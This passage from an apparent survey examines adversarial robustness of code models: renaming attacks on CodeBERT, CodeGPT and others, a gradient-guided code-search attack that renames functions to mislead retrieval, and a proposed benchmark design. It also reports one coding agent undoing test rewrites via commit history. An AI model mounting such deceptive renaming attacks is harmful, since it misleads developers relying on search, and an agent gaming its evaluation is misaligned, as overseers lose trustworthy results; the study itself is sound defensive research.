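| PLBART (encoder-decoder) | 27.51% | 25.05% | 55.06% | 35.87% |
| CodeGPT (decoder-only) | 21.95% | 16.31% | 38.28% | 25.51% |

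Du and colleagues write that CodeGPT's average is lower than CodeBERT's "by 37.88%" and than PLBART's by 35.87%. Their table shows that these figures are CodeBERT's and PLBART's own averages. The gaps are 12.4 and 10.4 percentage points.

Attacks on CodeGPT had the lowest success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and task, including all five for summarization. Without summarization, the average success rate would be 19.1% for CodeGPT, 25.1% for CodeBERT and 26.3% for PLBART, which would halve CodeGPT's lead over CodeBERT. The models are also hardest to compare on summarization, because CodeBERT needs an extra decoder for this task and CodeGPT's summaries were the worst of the three before any attack, with a BLEU score of 15.36.

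Duan and colleagues later found a different robustness ranking in vulnerability detection. ALERT succeeded on 62.46% of programs against CodeGPT and 50.49% against CodeBERT, although the two models had similar clean accuracy (65.23% and 63.76%). In summarization, however, CodeGPT again did better than CodeBERT. Duan and colleagues' own attack, Strike, succeeded on about 98% to 99% of programs against all three models in vulnerability detection, which is too close to 100% to compare the models' robustness.

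### Large differences within a design

Zeng, Tan and colleagues attacked eight models on Devign in *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (2022). Their simplest attack gave random new names to randomly chosen local variables and parameters.

| Model | Design | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
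| CodeGPT | decoder-only | 63.49% | 34.76% | 45% |
| CodeT5 | encoder-decoder | 63.62% | 26.13% | 59% |
| CodeBERT | encoder-only | 63.68% | 22.71% | 64% |
| CoTexT | encoder-decoder | 61.48% | 20.37% | 67% |
| CodeTrans | encoder-decoder | 63.03% | 18.92% | 70% |
| PLBART | encoder-decoder | 60.77% | 12.64% | 79% |
| GraphCodeBERT | encoder-only | 63.35% | 6.47% | 90% |
| ContraCode | encoder-only | 58.42% | 3.75% | 94% |

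Zeng and colleagues suggest that CodeGPT's robustness may come from its decoder-only design, but say that more research is needed. Design does not explain all the differences in their results. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT share a design, have 125 million parameters each and were almost equally accurate before the attack, but GraphCodeBERT lost about 25 percentage points more of its correct answers. That gap is wider than the 19 points between CodeBERT and CodeGPT.

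CodeGPT was the only decoder-only model of the eight, and it would come first one time in eight even if the ranking were random. Du and colleagues add little independent evidence about the decoder-only design, because they attacked the same pre-trained model. CodeGPT was also not the most robust model in summarization, where the random attack removed 77% of its BLEU score and 71% of CoTexT's.

The ranking of models within a design can also change. GraphCodeBERT did much worse than CodeBERT here, but in the ALERT paper it was much harder to fool on clone detection.

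The models differ in several other ways that could affect robustness:

- **Training data:** CodeGPT trained on 1.1 or 1.6 million functions, depending on the version, and CodeBERT on 6.4 million. Zeng and colleagues give 680 million for PLBART, while a later comparison of code models gives 230 million.
- **Training goal:** CodeT5 learned to recognize which tokens are identifiers, which Zeng and colleagues think may help it ignore odd names. It lost fewer correct answers than CodeTrans and CoTexT, which have the same architecture and size, but their training data also differed.
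- **Size:** ContraCode learned to treat rewritten versions of a program as equivalent, yet it did worst. It also has only 23 million parameters, so its result does not show that this kind of training fails.
- **Tokenizer:** A name that is one token for one model may be four for another, so the same renaming changes their inputs by different amounts.

CodeGPT's result may also not show useful robustness. When Zeng and colleagues tried more names per variable, CodeBERT's accuracy fell further, from 22.71% to 13.94%, but CodeGPT's fell only from 34.76% to 33.38%. CodeGPT may have classified those functions correctly without relying on the names, or it may have given many functions the same default answer regardless of their content. Separate results for vulnerable and clean functions would help distinguish these explanations.

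Training data can change robustness even when the model's design stays the same. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six GPT-type models on 33 datasets each, producing 198 variants. Training on task descriptions with typos, synonyms and rephrasings usually reduced the damage from such changes by around 4% to 6%, but lowered performance on unaltered descriptions by about 1% to 3%. The study altered the descriptions, not the code, so its results don't measure robustness to renaming attacks.

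### How to isolate architecture

*Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining* (Niu, Li et al., 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares 15 code models, all but CodeT5 pre-trained again on the same functions from CodeSearchNet, with nearly the same vocabulary size and 500,000 training steps. This changed some rankings. In published results on Devign, CoTexT was 2.8 points more accurate than PLBART, but after re-pretraining PLBART was ahead by 0.3 points.

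Niu and colleagues ran no attacks, and their encoder-decoder models were twice as large as the others. They therefore do not compare encoder-decoder models with the other two designs. An experiment on architecture and robustness could extend their approach in five steps:

1. Train several copies of each design from different random starting weights, with the same data, tokenizer, number of parameters and amount of computation.
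2. Fine-tune every copy on the same examples for the same task.
3. Attack only the programs that every copy classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy do not change which programs count.
4. Give every attack the same query budget and take the new names from a source unrelated to any of the victim models.
5. Compare the gap between designs with the spread among copies of one design.

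The last step matters most, because testing 4,000 programs on one copy per design still gives only one example of each design.

The training objective would still be a confounder. Encoder-only models usually learn to fill in blanks and decoder-only models to predict the next token, so a gap in robustness between them could come from either the architecture or the objective. An encoder-decoder model can learn either way, so training some copies with each objective would give an idea of how much the objective matters.

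Such an experiment is feasible for small models. At the speeds Niu and colleagues report, pre-training on four Nvidia V100 processors took about eight days for an encoder-only or decoder-only model and 18 days for an encoder-decoder model. Pre-training five copies of each of the three designs would take roughly 170 days on the same hardware, or less if the encoder-decoder models were cut to the size of the others. The result might not hold for models thousands of times larger.

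### Training the same model again

Two fine-tuned copies of the same model can perform differently, because fine-tuning involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Zeng and colleagues ran each of their eight models five times. None of the papers that introduced these models clearly stated how many runs its results were based on.

The scores Zeng and colleagues got differed from the published ones by only 1.37% on average, but that was enough to reverse some rankings. The PLBART paper reported an accuracy of 63.18% on Devign for PLBART and 62.08% for CodeBERT. Zeng and colleagues got 60.77% for PLBART and 63.68% for CodeBERT. In clone detection, PLBART had a published lead of 0.7 F1 points over CodeBERT, but its best and worst runs differed by 0.84 points. CodeGPT varied most, beating all the other models in one run and falling behind them in another.

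These are clean scores, and the spread in attack success rates could be larger or smaller. Two copies can classify the same programs correctly but with different confidence, so a small change may flip only one copy's answer. Duan and colleagues repeated their experiments three times, but averaged the three results for each program before testing for significance. Their test therefore shows whether Strike's lead would hold on other programs, but doesn't show whether it would hold on newly trained models.

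Larger models vary between fine-tuning runs as well. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a method for teaching language models to use private code libraries. It repeats the whole process four times on each of three models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters, generating new training data each time. The standard deviations ranged from 0.33 to 1.49 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.49 points, two single runs of the same method would differ by more than four points about one time in 20. A four-point difference is small next to the method's 24-point gain on one model, but larger than many of the differences between competing attacks or models.

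### Missing checkpoints

Researchers could avoid this variation by attacking the same trained copy, but they need its weights. Hort and colleagues checked 12 entries on CodeXGLUE's vulnerability detection leaderboard. Nine came with pre-trained weights, but only three, PLBART and two versions of VulBERTa, came with weights fine-tuned for the task.

Hort and colleagues tested VulBERTa and PLBART because fine-tuned weights were available for both. None of the five most accurate entries had fine-tuned weights available, including UniXcoder, which ranked first with 69.29% accuracy. Anyone who wants to attack UniXcoder on this task therefore has to fine-tune a new copy.

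The table covers only what the developers of the leaderboard entries shared. Other teams may have released their own copies, as Yang and colleagues did with the models they attacked with ALERT.

Code for pre-training is also incomplete. Of the 15 models that Niu and colleagues compared, seven had complete public code, and five had only pre-trained weights and fine-tuning code. The other three had no fully correct public code, so Niu and colleagues had to write it themselves. One of these was a version of CodeGPT, the model behind the idea that decoder-only models are more robust.

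### Prompts instead of fine-tuning

Large language models remove part of this problem. Researchers usually prompt them instead of fine-tuning them, so two teams can test the same weights if the developer has published them. But the result now depends on the prompt, the settings and how researchers read the answer.

Spiess and colleagues used an existing prompt with worked examples and left the commercial models on their default settings, as many programmers do. Defaults can differ between models, for example in how much a model reasons before it answers, so differences in the models' results may be partly due to their settings. When a model gave several answers, Spiess and colleagues chose to count the response as correct if any of them was right.

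A model can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether models can recognize faulty refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that should have preserved its behavior but didn't. With one attempt per case, GPT-5.4 was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model, was right 80.5% of the time. With five attempts, the figures rose to 97.3% and 92.9%. GPT-OSS-20B must therefore have given different answers to the same question in at least 12% of cases.

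This variation can make an attack look successful when it has no effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and an attack tries 30 new names and stops at the first wrong answer. Even if the names make no difference, the attack will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Researchers can estimate this effect by sending the original program to the model 30 times. They can also rerun each successful attack example to see whether the wrong answer persists.

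Many older attacks need confidence scores, which a commercial service may not provide. Zeng and colleagues compared two attacks that both replace names with similar words. TextFooler uses the scores, whereas Hard-Label was designed to use only the model's final answer. On vulnerability detection, TextFooler was more effective against six of the eight models and needed about 133 queries per program, compared with 926 for Hard-Label. The attacks also search differently, so the missing scores may not explain the whole difference. Still, a low success rate against a commercial model may mean only that the attacker had less information.

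Providers update commercial models, and no choice of settings can solve this problem. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the test. Publishing the altered programs and the model's raw answers would at least let others check the scoring.

### Recent large models on rewritten code

A second experiment by Spiess and colleagues affects how to interpret GPT-5.2's drop to about 76% after renaming. They left 684 programs unchanged and asked for each program's output on ten new inputs.

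| Model | Accuracy, original input | Accuracy, new inputs | Programs with every new input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% | 82.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% | 56.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% | 97.16% |

GPT-5.2 lost almost as much accuracy when only the input changed as when the variable names did, so sensitivity to names cannot fully explain the drop. The new inputs were not much harder in themselves, since the other two models handled them. This suggests that GPT-5.2 memorized some of the published answers during training and that its real accuracy on this task is closer to 80%. If so, renaming lowers that accuracy by only a few points.

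Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be more robust because it is a compressed version of a larger model, but they do not test this explanation. Different default settings could also explain why it did better than GPT-5.2.

Models rank differently on different kinds of change. Gemini 3 Pro did best on renamed programs and new inputs, but it predicted the right error 48.56% of the time when a new input made the program fail, compared with 71.95% for GPT-5 Nano and 14.77% for GPT-5.2.

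Rewriting the code hardly changes the performance of some recent models. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* reports this for GPT-5.4, but cautions that the result holds only for the rewrites tested and is not evidence against memorization.

An agent's robustness also depends on its scaffold, the program that lets the model read files and run commands. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in two scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE agent, on rewritten tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was among the most robust models in mini-SWE agent but the most fragile in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues found no ranking of the models that held in both scaffolds, so researchers who compare these models' robustness need to say which scaffold they used.

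### An attack built on one model and used on others

An attacker who cannot inspect a commercial model can use a public one to prepare the attack. Wang and colleagues did this in August 2026 with their code-search attack, using CodeT5+ to choose new names for identifiers in irrelevant snippets.

Their attack estimates how much each possible replacement would increase the similarity between a snippet and a search query. For a token t and a replacement t′, the estimate is

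influence = (e(t′) − e(t)) · Σᵢ gᵢ

where e(t) is the vector that CodeT5+ uses for t, and gᵢ is the gradient of the similarity score at the i-th place where t occurs. The attack adds a bonus for replacements that resemble a word in the query and picks the highest total. New names must also keep the style of the old ones, such as underscores between words. In one example, the query was "fastest way to load data", and the attack renamed a function from `write_fits` to `load_fast`. The function still wrote a file.

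The attack worked on all the search models. On 10,000 Python pairs, it raised the average similarity (multiplied by 100) by 38.86 points on CodeT5+, 39.25 on Nomic-embed-code (roughly 60 times larger than CodeT5+), and 27.13 on the commercial Voyage-code-3.

Wang and colleagues also asked two general-purpose language models to pick the function that matched a description, after replacing two of the wrong candidates with altered ones. The next table shows the models' accuracies, averaged over five programming languages, when they left out parts of the attack.

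| Version of the attack | Similarity gain, CodeT5+ | Similarity gain, Nomic-embed-code | Accuracy, GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Full attack | 38.86 | 39.25 | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Without gradients | 30.91 | 35.35 | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Without the bonus for query words | 30.93 | 22.68 | 88.4% | 86.6% |
| Without keeping the naming style | 39.48 | 39.95 | 90.4% | 91.4% |

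These results show that the models all rely on names, not that they share a hidden flaw that the attack discovered in CodeT5+. Without gradients, the attack mostly copies words from the query into the code, yet it kept 90% of its effect on Nomic-embed-code and more than 60% on the two language models. Any model that treats names as evidence of what code does would react this way, whatever its architecture or training data, and programmers who only skimmed the code might make the same mistake.

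The gradients do contribute, since the attack still raised similarity on Nomic-embed-code by 22.68 points without the bonus for query words. Some of what misleads CodeT5+ therefore also misleads the larger model. But the gradients often favour words related to the query, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The weakness also differs across models. Dropping the style rule made the attack slightly stronger against the search models but much weaker against GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Wang and colleagues think the attack weakened against the language models because the names were incoherent and therefore less convincing.

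The failure of adversarial examples to transfer from one model to another is poor evidence that the second model is robust. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+ on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples to defend it. Examples prepared on the original model raised similarity by 39.90 points on that model but by only 4.00 on the fine-tuned one. New examples prepared on the fine-tuned model raised similarity by 34.70 points, so a test with only the transferred examples would have made the defence look successful.

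Transfer results also depend on which public model the attacker starts from. On the same Python pairs, examples prepared on OASIS, another public search model, raised similarity on Voyage-code-3 by 19.04 points instead of 27.13. Two commercial models can therefore be compared this way only if the attacks on both start from the same public model. Even then, one may look more robust only because it is less similar to that public model.

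## What a standard benchmark would need to contain

Researchers have built several robustness benchmarks for code models since 2022, but most of them measure the effect of random changes, not of attacks. Research on image recognition has had a standard benchmark for attacks since 2020, and much of its design would carry over to code.

### ReCode and its worst-case score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, introduced a robustness benchmark for models that write Python. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the code-search attack.) It uses two public collections of short programming problems with unit tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and makes about 30 kinds of change to the prompts. They fall into four groups:

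- Docstring: typos, synonyms or a round trip through German in the description of the task.
- Function name: a typo or a new style, such as `findCharLong` for `find_char_long`.
- Syntax: a renamed variable, a rewritten loop or dead code in a half-finished solution that the model has to complete.
- Format: extra blank lines, tabs instead of spaces, or a long line split in two.

For each kind of change, ReCode creates s random versions of a prompt, normally five. Its main score, robust pass@k, gives credit only if the model succeeds on all of them:

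robust pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − rc, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of programs the model writes for each version, and C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. The count rc includes i only if the model's i-th program is correct for all s versions. With one program per version, the score is the share of problems that the model solves in all s versions.

Robust pass@1 can mislead if a model's answers vary randomly. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, however the prompt is worded. Its pass@1 is 90%, but its robust pass@1 over five versions of the prompt is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the model looks sensitive to wording when it isn't. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their main results by making each model always choose its most likely next token.

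The largest model they tested, CodeGen-16B-mono, got these results on HumanEval:

| Group of changes | Solved, original prompt | Solved in every version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 30% |
| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 71% |
| Format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 36% |

To count as robust in this table, the model had to solve every version of every change in the group. For docstrings, that meant ten kinds of change with five versions each. Adding an eleventh kind could therefore lower the score of an unchanged model.

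The worst-case score also magnifies errors in the prompts, because one bad prompt is enough to fail a problem. Annotators compared 150 altered prompts with the originals, and for 90% of them a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved. If each prompt independently had a 10% chance of being faulty, 41% of problems would have at least one faulty prompt among five. Some of the faults are slight and may not change which program is correct.

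When building ReCode, Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use the model's answers to search for a damaging change, because these take more computation and make naturalness harder to control. So ReCode measures how well a model handles input from careless users, and gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. Researchers still use its changes. *SemRep* (2026) applied them to one of its two benchmarks but not to the other, whose inputs were mostly library calls with little to alter.

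### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

ReCode covers only one language, and its unit tests are weak. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extends ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and translates a stricter set of tests into all three. Stricter tests matter because a wrong program can pass a short test suite. One generated Java function passed all the original tests but failed on a list of negative numbers.

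Rabbi and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably more robust, whereas robust pass rates in ReCode mostly rose with size within a model family. Both can be true, since a larger model may solve more problems in every version and still fail a larger share of the problems it solved before they were changed. The new benchmark still uses random changes, and its problems come from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training.

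Generated code can pass every test and still be insecure. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore uses CWEval, a benchmark that scores functional correctness and security together. None of the earlier studies of altered prompts that it reviews measured security.

Researchers have not agreed on how to score robustness. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) measures it as the standard deviation of a model's performance across rewrites of the same task. By that measure, a model that solves 10% of the problems under every rewrite is more robust than one that varies between 70% and 90%. The standard deviation is therefore informative only when reported alongside accuracy.

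For clone detection, *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) applies combinations of rewrites to three datasets, using three random seeds. Detectors that read code as tokens, trees or graphs had 25 results with an original F1 score above 90%, and 21 of these fell by at least 10 points. CodeBERT's score fell from 94.06% to 19.89% on Google Code Jam. The study also reports separate results for the pairs that the rewrites changed. This is useful because a rewrite that rarely applies has little effect on the overall average, even if it greatly lowers scores on the pairs it changes.

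Mahmud and colleagues took the most care to account for chance in their study of coding agents. For each of 54 tasks, they ran each agent 20 times on the original code base and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The largest average fall in success rate among 16 combinations of model, scaffold and dataset was 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in six combinations, compared with about one expected by chance. Three tasks accounted for roughly two thirds of the 6.7-point fall, so a different selection of tasks could have given a very different average.

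A standard benchmark should give every model the same altered programs, prepared in advance, and remove the project's change history. In this study, the model under test picked the keywords that determined what dead code to insert for two of the transformations, so the models may not have been tested on the same variants. One agent also looked at the change history, found the rewrites in the latest commit and undid them.

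### The precedent in image recognition

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack. Published defences had often looked much stronger than they were because their designers had tested them against weak or badly tuned attacks.

RobustBench has a precise threat model. In one of its leaderboards for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the attacker knows everything about the model and can change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The score is meant to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can test every allowed change, so the leaderboard reports accuracy under strong attacks, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

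The organizers themselves test every entry with the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. It runs three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack in sequence, each on the images whose classification the previous ones failed to change. None of the attacks needs tuning for a particular model. By 2021 the organizers had published more than 120 evaluations and released over 80 of the models, so designers of new attacks no longer had to rely on the same two well-known defences.

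The benchmark also flags an entry if the black-box attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Gradient-based attacks use more information than black-box ones and should normally do better, so a further drop that large probably means that something is interfering with the gradients and the score may be wrong. The rule came from a case in which a paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its model. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and running the black-box attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

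Croce and colleagues exclude models that answer with some randomness, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. The same rule in a code benchmark would exclude most commercial language models. Code also has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because a small edit to a program can completely change what it does. A code benchmark would instead have to list the allowed changes, and someone would have to check them.

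### Threat model and query budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because a claim of robustness is otherwise impossible to refute. A benchmark for vulnerability detection could define the goal as making the detector call a vulnerable function safe, so making it flag a safe function would not count. It would specify whether the attacker sees weights, confidence scores or only final answers. It would also provide a numbered list of allowed transformations, state when each one preserves the program's behavior, and specify where new names may come from and how many identifiers an attack may rename.

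A standard benchmark would need to set the query budget as a number. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker cannot send queries in the millions, but give no specific limit. A benchmark could record the attack's success rate after 100, 1,000 and 3,000 queries per program, since 3,000 is about the most that MHM can use at its usual settings. It would count queries used to rank identifiers towards the budget and report queries to a stand-in model separately.

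### Data with a fixed identity

Two studies can name the same dataset but use different sets of problems. Liu and colleagues used 161 HumanEval problems and 427 MBPP problems, while the percentages in ReCode correspond to 164 and 974. A benchmark should therefore give each release a version number and publish a hash of every public file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. Hashes would have made it easy to check whether the Strike paper used Juliet or Devign.

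The organizers should remove near copies before splitting the data, and keep all functions from one project in the same split. They should also have people check a random sample of labels, and publish the error rate. For a margin of error of two percentage points at an attack success rate of 30%, each task needs about 2,000 programs that the model classifies correctly, or roughly 3,100 programs in total if clean accuracy is 65%.

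The data would have a public part for development and a hidden part for official scores. Publishing scores on both parts would show how much a method depends on programs its designers had seen. The operator could also publish a hash of the entire hidden archive, which would reveal nothing useful about the programs but would let outsiders check later that nobody changed them between two submissions.

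### Models, seeds and reference attacks

Rebuilding someone else's model is slow and can change the result. Carlini and colleagues mention one project in which researchers spent five times as long re-implementing image defences as testing them. The benchmark should therefore distribute the exact fine-tuned weights, with hashes. For small models, it should include about five copies fine-tuned with different random seeds, because researchers cannot tell from a single copy whether a result depends on the training run. For commercial models, the best available substitute is to record the exact version, the date, all settings and the raw answers in a separate table, and to mark any model that its provider has withdrawn.

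Random answers also raise the question of how to divide a limited number of runs. Mahmud and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an average success rate when R runs cover R/K altered versions, with K runs each:

variance = (K σ² + ν) / R

where σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty and ν how much the model varies on a single version. The variance is lowest at K = 1, so one run on each of 20 versions gives a more precise average than four runs on each of five. This holds only for averages. Confirming an individual adversarial example still takes repeated runs on it and on the original program.

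The reference attacks should come as code that runs with one command, and should differ from each other. A reasonable first set would include random renaming, renaming with natural names, and rewriting of statements. As in AutoAttack, each attack would run only on the programs where the earlier ones failed. The combined success rate can be much higher than that of the best single attack. If one attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 programs and another on 250, with 100 programs in common, the better attack has a success rate of 30%, but the two together reach 45%.

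A code benchmark could flag a result as unreliable in any of these cases:

- A random search does better than a guided one with the same names and query budget.
- Doubling the query budget raises the success rate noticeably, so the search had not finished.
- The model often changes its answer on the unaltered program.
- The reference attacks fail on a deliberately weak model that the organizers include as a test.

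### Validity checks and scores

Published transformations often change what a program does, so the benchmark has to check every successful example automatically. It would compile the altered program, run its tests and compare the results with those of the original. If a check fails, the attack would continue searching with its remaining budget. Mahmud and colleagues show how to test the transformations themselves. They applied each of their 14 transformations at every possible place in three projects, and all 42,971 tests gave the same results as before. Because tests can miss changes, people should still read a sample of the altered programs.

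The main score would be valid flips divided by correctly classified programs. The benchmark should also report clean accuracy and the share of all programs that the model still gets right after the attack, since leakage can affect these measures differently. A published script should calculate all of them, so that nobody has to interpret a formula.

Each score also needs a confidence interval and a statement of what the interval covers. Mahmud and colleagues' intervals, for instance, cover variation between runs on their 54 tasks, but not variation from the choice of tasks. For fine-tuned models, the benchmark should report the lowest and highest results among the copies.

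Results should stay separate for each task, language and kind of transformation, because success criteria differ between tasks.

The benchmark would need to publish raw predictions so that readers can recalculate the results and compare attacks program by program. The public file needs one row per program, with the original and altered code, the model's prediction for each, the number of queries and the outcome of each validity check. For hidden programs, the operator can publish the same rows without the code.

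### Transformations that defences have not seen

If all of a benchmark's transformations are public, developers can train a model on them and get a good score without making it robust to anything else. Risse and Böhme (2023) tested whether this happens in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned six vulnerability detectors, including CodeBERT, PLBART and UniXcoder, and used 11 transformations, such as renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs and removing comments.

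For each transformation, they first altered only the test functions and measured how much a detector's score fell. They then altered the training functions in the same way, trained a new detector and tested it again. Finally, they tested the new detector on functions altered by each of the other ten transformations. The table converts their average results into points. Its second and third rows are calculated from the percentages they report, which I read as shares of the original loss.

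| Training data | Loss of accuracy, Devign | Loss of F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Altered in the same way as the test data | about 0.8 points | about 1.5 points |
| Altered in a different way | about 3.3 points | about 7.6 points |

Training on the same transformation recovered 69.0% of the loss on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, another collection of C and C++ code. Training on a different one increased the loss by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. The increase on Devign is less than one point, so it is safer to conclude only that the training did not help there. The results may slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because one of the 11 transformations applies a random choice of the other ten, so some of the "different" pairs overlap.

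Earlier studies found that such protection does carry over, but they trained and tested on similar changes. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained models on examples from ALERT and tested them on MHM, and both attacks rename variables. A benchmark should therefore hold back entire families of transformations. Its operator could, for instance, publish the renaming and dead-code transformations and use statement reordering only in the hidden test. The operator would have to replace the hidden family once it became known.

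Risse and Böhme also tested code changes that should alter a detector's answer. They paired 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign with the versions that programmers had later fixed. Detectors trained on the usual data could not distinguish the vulnerable versions from the fixed ones, and on average did worse than random guessing. Wrong labels cannot fully explain this. In a check of 100 functions labelled vulnerable, 68 were vulnerable, 23 were not and nine remained undecided, so a perfect detector would still agree with at least 84% of the labels in the paired data.

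Such pairs belong in a robustness benchmark because they reveal when a model gives every program the same answer. The attack success rate against that model would be zero, but it would get only half of the pairs right.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

The main objection to a standard set of attacks is that developers will build defences that stop those attacks and little else. Carlini and colleagues see very limited use in testing a defence with existing attacks at their default settings, since those attacks were designed for earlier defences. The same problem has already appeared in code search, where a fine-tuned model resisted adversarial examples made to fool its predecessor but not new ones made to fool the fine-tuned model.

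Using a wider set of attacks only partly helps. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a test of 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved.

Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers. Random testing cannot replace adaptive attacks because it usually misses rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

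Adaptive attacks are harder to compare, however, because their success depends on the skill and time of whoever designs them, and a famous model will attract more attempts than an obscure one. RobustBench handles this with two columns, one for accuracy under the standard attacks and one for the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. A code benchmark could do the same and require anyone who submits a defence to include the strongest attack they could design against it. The first column would be better for comparing models, and the second for estimating how secure a particular model is.

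New test sets make it harder to tune a defence to particular programs. The organizers could replace the hidden programs and one family of transformations each year, and run the old models on the new set so that scores from different years can be compared. But if a defence blocks a whole method of attack, for example by hiding confidence scores, a new test set will not expose its weaknesses unless the attacks change as well.

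### Guarantees for every allowed change

A mathematical guarantee would cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents EnBecome, a method meant to provide such a guarantee for renaming. EnBecome makes 100 copies of a program and randomly edits characters in about 90% of the identifiers in each copy. The model classifies all the copies, and the majority answer becomes the prediction.

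An attacker who renames a few identifiers can influence only those copies in which a renamed identifier escaped editing. If that happens rarely enough, the majority cannot change. Let h be the number of identifiers in the program, k the number left unedited in each copy and r the number the attacker renames. The answer is safe if

p_low − β · p_high > 0.5, with β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where p_low and p_high are statistical bounds on the share of copies that get this answer, and β is the chance that at least one renamed identifier stays unedited. The largest r that meets the condition is the certified radius. Suppose a function has seven identifiers, one of which stays unedited in each copy, and the bounds are 0.90 and 0.99. For r = 2, β is 2/7 and the left side is 0.62, so the answer is safe. For r = 3 it falls to 0.48, so the certified radius is 2. (The paper sometimes uses k for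 the number of edited identifiers, but at its settings that reading would never give a radius above zero.)

Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 on Devign-style defect detection with CodeBERT, for functions that average 6.55 identifiers. The defence lowered the average success rate of the MHM, ALERT and CODA attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract describes the change as a drop. Classifying one function took 0.72 seconds with the defence, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for two defences that retrain the model.

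However, the proof of the guarantee assumes that editing an identifier removes every trace of the attacker's name, as blanking it out would. EnBecome only inserts, replaces or deletes characters, so `env` may become `enQv`, which is still recognizable. The attacker's names can therefore influence more copies than the formula allows for. Replacing each selected name with an unrelated one would fix this, but might reduce accuracy. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent. Using β alone in place of β · p_high would avoid that assumption, and would be only slightly stricter when nearly all the copies agree.

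Even a corrected guarantee would cover only renaming, and on average fewer than two names per function. It would apply only to the tested programs and would not make the answers more accurate. Han and colleagues also report no attack designed against the voting procedure, so the 9.74% may be too optimistic. A benchmark could list certified radii in a separate column, but it would still need attacks to measure robustness beyond those radii.

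### Existing benchmarks compared with the specification

None of the four projects in the next table has a hidden set of programs, and only RobustBench is designed around an attacker. The benchmark by Rabbi and colleagues largely follows ReCode's design but covers more languages and uses stricter tests.

| Requirement | ReCode | Mahmud and colleagues | Risse and Böhme | RobustBench (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
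| Threat model and budget | random changes, five versions of each | random rewrites, 20 variants per task | 11 fixed transformations, no attacker | full knowledge, limited change to each image |
| Public code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden programs or images | no | no | no | no |
| Held-out transformations | no | no | yes | no, but outsiders can submit attacks |
| Fixed models | public models | partly, Claude Opus 4.5 is commercial | public pre-trained models and training scripts | over 80 released models |
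| Validity check | people rated a sample | test suites of three projects | measure of naturalness | limit on the size of changes |
| Uncertainty | no intervals in the main results | 95% intervals for variation between runs | spread over models and transformations | variation between seeds for a few models |
| Separate results | by dataset and kind of change | by dataset, model and scaffold | by dataset | by dataset and threat model |
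| Flag for unreliable scores | no | no | no | yes |

### A minimal report

The following report covers one attack on one model. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
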